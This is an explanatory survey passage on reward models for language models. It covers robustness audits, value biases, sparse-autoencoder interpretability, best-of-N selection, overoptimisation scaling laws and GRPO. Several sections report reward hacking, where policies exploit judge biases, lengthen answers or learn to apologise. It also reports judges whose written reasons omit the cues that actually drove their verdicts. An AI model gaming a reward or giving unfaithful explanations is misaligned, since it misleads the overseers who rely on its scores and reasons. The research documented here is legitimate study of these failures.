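If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, an effect size of 0.45 means that average confidence fell by 0.09, for example from 0.89 to 0.80. To check whether chance could explain a drop, the program randomly flips the signs of the $\Delta_i$ many times. If the change had no systematic effect, these random versions should often produce a result as large as the real one.

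Five of the ten changes, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, affect the prompt. The other five, such as synonyms, translation or Markdown formatting, affect the responses. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench. The table shows some of the effect sizes for chat. A positive number means a loss of confidence, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Model | Web link | Synonyms | Translation | Longer | Markdown |
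|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, cleaned data (Gemma, 27B) | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.077 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | −0.165 | 0.350* | 0.500* | −0.216 | −0.117 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 0.186 | 0.347* | 0.435* | −0.197 | −0.107 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 0.255* | 0.449* | 0.549* | −0.382 | −0.489 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, generative judge | 0.239* | 0.262* | 0.241* | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed, though their table marks at least one significant drop for 22. Synonyms and translation caused the most trouble. The researchers suspect that the models rely on particular words more than on meaning. But a synonym can slightly change a sentence's meaning, so some loss of confidence may be justified. Models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

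A reward model can pass the test without being good. The older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model shows no significant drop, although it gets most of RM-Bench's hard pairs wrong. The Llama version of Skywork-V2 is far more accurate but shows significant drops for six of the ten changes. The test only compares a model's confidence before and after each change, so a model that scored every pair as a tie would always pass, because its confidence would stay at 0.5.

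Zang and colleagues also trained language models with ten of the reward models, once in normal conditions and once with altered prompts and responses. The greater a reward model's measured weakness, the more the altered conditions hurt the language model trained with it, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But they chose five strong and five weak reward models, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and they trained on chat prompts from the same benchmark they had used for the audit.

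### The best and worst single words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tried every possible one-token response instead of choosing edits. They used ten reward models, including ArmoRM, two QRM models and three from Skywork. With each model, they scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 tokens for each Llama model and 256,000 for each Gemma model.

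A small Gemma-based model gave variations of "love" some of its highest scores, while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" above "love". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately often in rejected responses, so models learn to give the words themselves low scores.

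They then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where users had made 1.8 million comparisons between roughly 7,500 things, people and ideas. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the models' agreement with people was 0.29 on average, and their agreement with one another was 0.55. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the website's users but about 6,600th on average among the models. The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

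Even first place varied between models. "Unconditional love" ranked first for five of them, "Compassion" for QRM-Gemma, "Imagination" for Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter model and "Sports bra" for another.

Common words also tended to get higher scores, although a word's frequency shouldn't matter here. For the prompt about the "best" thing, the effect was significant in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. For the prompt about the "worst" thing, it remained significant in eight after the same control.

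The search covers every one-token answer, so it can reveal associations that no auditor would have thought to test. But reward models learn mostly from full responses, and the score for a single word may be a poor guide to how that word affects a paragraph's score. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to look for longer responses with high and low scores. They found similar patterns, though they could not search every longer response.

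### Values inherited from the backbone

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). It used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "family". Across 54 prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing.

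The same difference exists in the language models before anyone turns them into reward models. Christian and colleagues measured it with a variant of DPO's implicit reward. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, the word's score is

$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

The factor at the front gives little weight to words that neither model is likely to write. A word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero. A word that goes from 10% to 60% has a log ratio of only 1.8 but a weighted score of 0.63. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

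To test whether preference training removes the difference, the researchers trained a Llama model with three billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion on Skywork's cleaned 2024 pairs, using identical settings. The gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In further runs with another dataset, the gap largely disappeared only after about 100,000 pairs or more. A similar gap between Qwen and the other two families remained even after 100,000 pairs.

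These runs trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have helped the backbone's tendencies persist. The study also measured scores on one-word answers and did not train a policy to see whether its longer texts would become more individualistic or more affectionate. Still, the controlled comparison shows that two developers who use the same preference data but different backbones can end up with reward models that favor different values.

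### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods infer what matters from a model's inputs and outputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder works on the hidden states inside the network. It learns to convert a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and to reconstruct the hidden state from that list. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one recognisable idea.

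Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around this method. They train the autoencoder on ordinary text and attach it halfway up a Llama 3 model, then discard the later layers. For the eight-billion-parameter backbone, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The score is a weighted sum of the active features,

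$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The weights and the remaining backbone layers learn from Skywork's cleaned pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A developer can then list exactly how much each feature added to a score or subtracted from it.

GPT-4o named the features after reading texts that activate them. One feature with a positive weight is called "calculations and programming", and one with a negative weight is called "harmful actions and advice". Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature to test whether such features control the score. Scores for good responses to safety prompts clearly rose, while other scores hardly changed.

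SARM's feature names are less exact than its sums. The feature called "ethical considerations" is also active for the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature for calculations presumably responds to wrong calculations as well as right ones, so it might be equally active for both answers to the oranges problem. SARM's features may therefore show that a score depends on mathematical content without showing which step is wrong.

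This design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's own eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs, though the difference could be due to chance. With an untrained encoder of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4. The paper calls SARM the best of the models it compares, but its table leaves out INF-ORM and QRM-Gemma, which both score above 76.

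Other papers use sparse autoencoders differently. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features that separate good responses from bad ones. On a test of truthfulness, these include one for "WRONG, untrue remarks" but also one for joking and pranks. *SteerRM* (2026) compares responses that differ only in style or format, finds the features in an existing reward model that respond to the difference, and suppresses them without retraining the model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that make preferences unstable when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

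### Whether written reasons explain a verdict

A generative reward model writes down its reasons, but those reasons explain its verdict only if they influenced it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with another one-change audit. They gave six general chat models pairs of responses to judge, with made-up labels such as ones dating one response to 1950 and the other to 2025. Then they swapped the labels and asked again, leaving the responses unchanged.

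On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when that response had the newer date, yet its explanations never mentioned the date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 did mention the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations for factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, Gemma 3 never mentioned it and Qwen3 did so only 5% of the time.

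These were older chat models not specifically trained as reward models, and each result is based on 100 pairs. The required output format also puts the verdict before the reason, so the models may have decided before they explained. A model that reasons first could do better, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reasoning models often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

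In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's reasons match those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into three to seven separate points, had the judge list its five main reasons, and measured the share of the expert's points that the judge's list covered. Even the best of 19 models covered only about 40%. When an expert made seven points, the maximum was 71%, because the judge gave only five reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower.

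In one example, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly chose the second response. The larger model's output noted that the first response broke the limit and left out the product's name. The smaller model's output listed the second response's emoji and a heading containing "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, but did not check the length.

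Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts lowered this agreement with experts during training. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the experts' reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earned nothing. Agreement rose to 37%, compared with 25% under the usual training, and accuracy improved by about three points on RM-Bench and seven on JudgeBench. *Judging the Justification* (2026) checks whether the written reasons are valid and support the verdict, without needing expert explanations.

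Neither method shows that the stated reasons caused the verdict. A judge could output the expert's reasons even if the emoji determined its verdict. But a written reason gives an auditor something specific to test. If the stated reason is that an advertisement is too long, the auditor can count its characters, shorten it and run the judge again. If the verdict stays the same after the auditor has corrected every fault the judge listed, something else must be causing it.

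## Using the score to select answers and train a model

A developer can use a score without knowing what it measures, as long as the answers improve. A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a fairly good predictor of improvement when the score is only used to select among finished answers. It is less reliable for training, which changes the responses that the reward model has to score.

### Selecting the best of several answers

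Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N. They took the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after imitation training and sampled 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. For each of 113 reward models, they then measured the quality of the responses it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result was 0.87.

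Benchmark scores therefore account for about three quarters of the variation in results ($0.87^2\approx0.76$). The 113 models cover a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation, so the benchmark is less helpful for choosing between two good models. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and code particularly well. Focus and Ties had weaker correlations, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

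Best-of-N alters the mix of responses that users receive. The KL divergence between the old mix and the new one depends only on N. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that score lower. Without selection, all ranks are equally likely. The highest of N ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

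For $N=16$ this is $2.77-0.94\approx1.84$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The responses that best-of-16 returns are $e^{1.84}\approx6.3$ times as likely, on a geometric average, as they were before selection. The distance grows slowly, to 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000.

Sampling more responses does not always lead to a better choice. Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose from up to 32 responses and found that on coding problems, many models' choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct program, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores higher.

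### Predicting the results of training

Malik and colleagues also trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results. But among reward models that suited the Tulu model, one that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 led to about the same result as one that scored 68.5, and both results were close to the DPO version's 60.3. They report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so their results would not show a decline later in training.

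Some reward models with higher benchmark scores did much worse because they didn't match the policy. The largest drop came from reward models with a different lineage, such as one built on Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1. Tulu 3 comes from the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Results also fell when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data and the policy was trained on Tulu's prompts. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap for reward models of a different lineage.

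Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading its checkpoint. A developer with a Tulu policy would use the same preference data and training method but start the reward model from Tulu.

Lineage seems to matter less in other experiments. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against the Llama version of Skywork-V2. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by a language model, rose from 63.1% to 68.6%. Its score on a creative-writing test, also judged by a language model, rose from 33.3 to 50.9. A reward model from a different family can therefore improve a policy, although one from the same family might have done better.

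A shared backbone does not guarantee success either. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO training of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. People then compared the trained models on Chatbot Arena and cast 12,190 votes. The table shows some of the results, each with a margin of error of about 10 points.

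| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene (70B) | 1216 |
| Athene (8B) | 1209 |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 1200 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 1189 |
| None (original Llama model) | 1178 |
| Skywork 2024 (8B) | 1176 |
| Skywork 2024 (27B) | 1173 |

The model trained with Athene scored 38 points higher than the original model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons between them. Training with either Skywork model brought no improvement, although both had high RewardBench scores and the smaller one had the same Llama 3.1 backbone as the policy.

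The best predictor of these results was accuracy on human votes, especially in a reward model's weakest categories, where the correlation reached 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. But with only nine reward models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also compared many possible predictors, so the 0.80 may be partly due to chance.

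### How far to optimise

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, made with GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters, called the gold model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against these models and tracked the gold model's score.

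With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the later decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-N would give:

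| N | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 samples give almost four fifths of the possible gain, and sampling more than 1,400 makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality declined more slowly. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar change in quality, so the safe KL distance differs between the two methods.

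As optimisation continues, true quality rises by less than the score and then falls. Noise can explain the smaller gains. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average is then only one point better on average, because part of its high score is noise. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this noise doesn't explain the decline, which probably comes from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a learned preference for length may keep raising scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

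Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that quality can start to fall before training completes one pass through the data.

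Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The best achievable gain rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to 10,000 improves the gain about as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but for the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

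Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain,

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL distance, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit. Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so the formula doesn't give a safe distance, but it suggests that ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. The derivation assumes that a comparison carries no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalise between similar texts. The experiments also reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model, so nobody has yet tested the rule in actual policy training.

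### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the policy's responses all get nearly the same score.

Suppose a policy gives four responses, each with a probability of 25%. Reward model A ranks them correctly, while reward model B swaps the middle two. Basic reinforcement learning raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its score minus the average score.

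| Response, worst to best | A's score | A's push | B's score | B's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.015 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.005 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.02 | +0.005 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | +0.015 | 3 | +1.5 |

Despite its mistake, B pushes the policy towards the best response 100 times as hard as A does. The KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn from A. With $\beta=0.1$ in the penalised reward, the best policy gives response 4 a probability of 29% under A and nearly 100% under B. Best-of-N would select response 4 with either model. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which may help explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than training results.

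Multiplying A's scores by 100 would fix this example. A more serious problem arises when a reward model separates kinds of text that the policy never writes, such as rude and polite replies, but barely separates the responses the policy does write. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before measuring score variance. In their main experiment, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality and used a small language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. They trained the reward models on the policy's responses, on other models' responses, or on both.

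| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The original ArmoRM was the measure of success. The compressed version ranked answers exactly as the original did, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models even improved the policy more than the original ArmoRM did. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and quality could fall.

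The improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, largely because the experiment included the artificially compressed model. High variance alone wasn't enough in a second experiment, where training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy, so a developer should measure both accuracy and variance on samples from that policy.

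### Standardising scores within a group

Many training runs now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and standardises their scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual formula for each response's advantage, which sets the strength and direction of its push:

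$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary offset for each prompt. Dividing by $s$ removes the difference in scale between reward models A and B, so A's small but correct differences now count as much as B's. Both models produce advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, though B still swaps the middle two.

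The division also enlarges meaningless differences. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a project in which groups of equally good responses had score variances of about 0.00001. Standardising turned this noise into full-sized, essentially random advantages, so the team kept the subtraction and dropped the division. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the same problem mathematically, showing that the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores.

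*SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that when a checker marks every answer in a group right, or every answer wrong, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on training. But a scalar model rarely gives exactly equal scores, so even a group of equally good answers produces a strong update. INF-ORM's 16-bit scores move in steps of about 0.03 in part of their range, so rounding alone could determine which answer scores highest.

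*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that not dividing by the standard deviation improved both quality and variety when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model. Its explanation is that standardising helps when score differences are reliable but hurts when they are small and noisy. *DIVA-GRPO* (2026) instead multiplies each advantage by the group's range of rewards, so groups with nearly equal rewards have less influence.

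### Signs of trouble

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a training score that rises while ratings from people or an independent judge stay flat or fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments designed to produce this pattern, using judges that favoured certain words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bias after a delay that varied greatly between runs, so one good check early in training is weak evidence that the policy won't exploit it later. These judges scored responses against written criteria, but scalar reward models can have similar biases.

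Increasingly long answers are another common sign of overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. However, in the 2024 study of DPO and related methods, correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Developers can also sample several responses to the same prompt and count the distinct phrases in them. If the number falls, the policy may be settling on one kind of answer, and reading the samples can show what kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy learned to produce them.

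### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to stop training when independent ratings stop improving. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. It made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Another option is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. If the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\beta d$, and going from four to five adds only $0.22\beta d$. They did not test this prediction, but the 2026 survey also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

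*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly corrects the reward model, without new labels, to make it more accurate on the current policy's responses. This led to a higher final reward than ordinary PPO with the same data. The result supports the view that overoptimisation comes partly from the policy moving away from the reward model's training data.

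Developers can also combine several reward models, average their weights or penalise uncertain scores, as Dorka does in risk-averse training with QRM. *Helping or Herding?* concludes that combining models reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it, because the models can share mistakes. Razin and colleagues suggest that using several models also helps because they are less likely to give all of a policy's responses nearly equal scores. *PIRA* (2025) calls many of these methods complex and hard to apply, although it is promoting a simpler alternative.

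Where the correct answer is known, a program can check a response against it and use the reward model only if they don't match. *BaseReward* gives a matching answer a reward of 1 and any other answer $\sigma(r)$, the logistic function of its score. In tests with images and text, this did better than the check alone on every reported measure. But $\sigma(r)$ depends on the score's arbitrary offset and can be close to 1 for a wrong answer. INF-ORM's score of 2.89 for the wrong answer to the oranges problem would become a reward of 0.95, only slightly less than the 1 given to the right answer.

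### Reward signals in recent models

Model developers report using scalar scores alongside other signals. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to check answers in mathematics and code, and a trained reward model for questions that rules can't check. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models while training the model to reason, because they feared it would learn to exploit them during large-scale training. They added preference rewards only in a later stage that covered general requests.

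That later stage used a scalar reward model for helpfulness. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it has R1's architecture with an added scoring head and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs whose average judgement showed a clear difference. The team trained a separate reward model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

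*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three signals for general training: fixed rules, a language model that compares responses with a reference answer, and a reward model that gives scalar scores when there is no reference. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. *GLM-5* (2026) uses rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, and describes the generative ones as harder to exploit but more variable in their judgements. DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM are all open-weight models from Chinese companies, and other developers may train theirs differently.

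Newer systems for multi-step tasks rely more on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses rules and rubrics to assign a reward of 0 or 1. It reports that computing rewards with generative models has become one of the main limits on training speed. A scalar model needs only one pass per response, so it remains practical for open-ended requests with no reference answer, such as creative writing. Developers also use scalar scores outside reinforcement learning, to pick the best of many sampled responses as examples for further training.

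## Choosing between a scalar score and a written judgement

A generative reward model may write a thousand tokens before it chooses between two responses, while a scalar model scores them without writing anything. The writing helps most with mathematics and with types of questions that were rare in the training data. For large numbers of familiar responses, it usually improves the judgement too little to justify the extra computation.

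### How RM-R1 reaches a verdict

RM-R1, which Chen and colleagues released in 2025, is a family of generative reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The model receives a prompt and two responses, and first labels the prompt as a chat task or a reasoning task. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. For a chat task, it writes a list of weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the responses on each one. It ends with a verdict, A or B. (The versions built on DeepSeek's reasoning models get a shorter instruction and organise their reasoning themselves.)

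In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven symptoms without explaining them, while response B explains seven. RM-R1 weights accuracy at 40%, completeness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It chooses B, partly on the grounds that A's "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" are not typical of the disease. A reader can check this reason, and the part about vision loss is doubtful because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

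Chen and colleagues trained the versions based on ordinary chat models in two stages. Each model first learned to imitate about 8,700 written judgements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted them. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being given the right one. Each model then went through reinforcement learning on 64,000 preference pairs. It wrote seven judgements of each pair, and a program gave each judgement +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

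GRPO then standardises these rewards within the group. If five of the seven verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each correct judgement gets an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one gets −1.58. Every token in a judgement gets the same advantage, even when a bad argument happens to end in the right verdict.

Bad arguments in written judgements often lead to the correct verdict because only two verdicts are possible, whereas in mathematics a wrong argument rarely leads to the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' judgements with human critiques and found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of correct verdicts from several leading models. The figure was 44% for the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of RM-R1. To address this, the paper adds a reward for critiques that resemble the human one, and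 uses a scalar reward model to estimate that reward where no human critique exists.

Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model scored 85.8 before any training and 89.5 after reinforcement learning alone. Adding written criteria raised the score to 90.1, sorting prompts into two types raised it to 90.8, and the imitation stage raised it to 91.4. Each of these three gains is close to the benchmark's standard error of about half a point, but their total of 1.9 points is probably real.

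### The case against scalar models

Chen and colleagues object that a scoring head gives no reasons for its score and has to produce it in one pass. A generative model can write more about a harder question. When they raised the limit on a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 512 to 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose clearly.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
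| Skywork 2024 (8B), scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| INF-ORM (70B), scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o, untrained judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| RM-R1 (7B, Qwen version) | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 (32B, Qwen version) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 (32B, DeepSeek version) | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The best RM-R1 model beats INF-ORM by 2.7 points on average. The whole lead comes from RM-Bench, the test of subtle differences, where it scores 91.8 on mathematics and INF-ORM scores 65.6. It trails INF-ORM on the other two benchmarks. The smallest Qwen version trails Skywork's scalar model of similar size. Jiao and colleagues report the same pattern for JudgeLRM, another seven-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which averages only 64.3 on these benchmarks. They conclude that reasoning is not enough if the model is too small.

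Later in 2025, however, the Llama version of Skywork-V2 beat every RM-R1 model on both RewardBench and RM-Bench without writing a judgement, so scoring in one pass doesn't always make a reward model less accurate. But a scalar score still doesn't show the reasons behind it.

Generative judges have improved too. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FARE, a family of judges trained on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of evaluation. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 90.5 on RM-Bench, compared with 81.5 for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 in the same tests. But almost all of this lead comes from FARE's backbone, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, which scored 89.9 without the extra training.

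FARE uses models that reason briefly or not at all, because ranking responses and training policies both need quick judgements. It also avoids RM-R1's method of solving the problem first, because a wrong solution can mislead the judge and solving a problem is often harder than checking an answer.

Written comparisons have another weakness, which is that the verdict can depend on the order of the two responses. The JudgeBench results for these models count a pair as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 54.3, FARE 64.3 and GPT-5 84.9. A scalar model scores each response separately, so the order can't affect it. Skywork-V2's JudgeBench average of 80.0 is therefore roughly comparable with these figures, and well above those of the two trained generative models, RM-R1 and FARE.

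### What it costs to score 16 responses

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each response has 350, and the instructions for a written judgement have 200. A pair of responses with its prompt and instructions then has 1,000 tokens, close to the average of 1,006 that *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports for RM-Bench. Suppose also that a written judgement has 500 tokens for each response it covers, so 1,000 for a pair.

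| Method | Passes or judgements | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 16 | 7,200 | 0 |
| One judgement of the whole list | 1 | 5,900 | 8,000 |
| A separate critique of each response | 16 | 10,400 | 8,000 |
| Knockout tournament | 15 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Six tournament rounds | 48 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Every pair | 120 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

A knockout among 16 responses needs 15 comparisons because each one eliminates a response. It finds a winner for best-of-N but doesn't rank the others, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scores software agents' attempts at a task with fewer comparisons than comparing every pair would take. With $n$ attempts, it runs $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+2$ rounds, or $n-1$ if that is fewer, and compares each attempt with at most one other per round. It then fits Bradley–Terry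 scores to the results. For 16 responses, it would run six rounds of eight comparisons.

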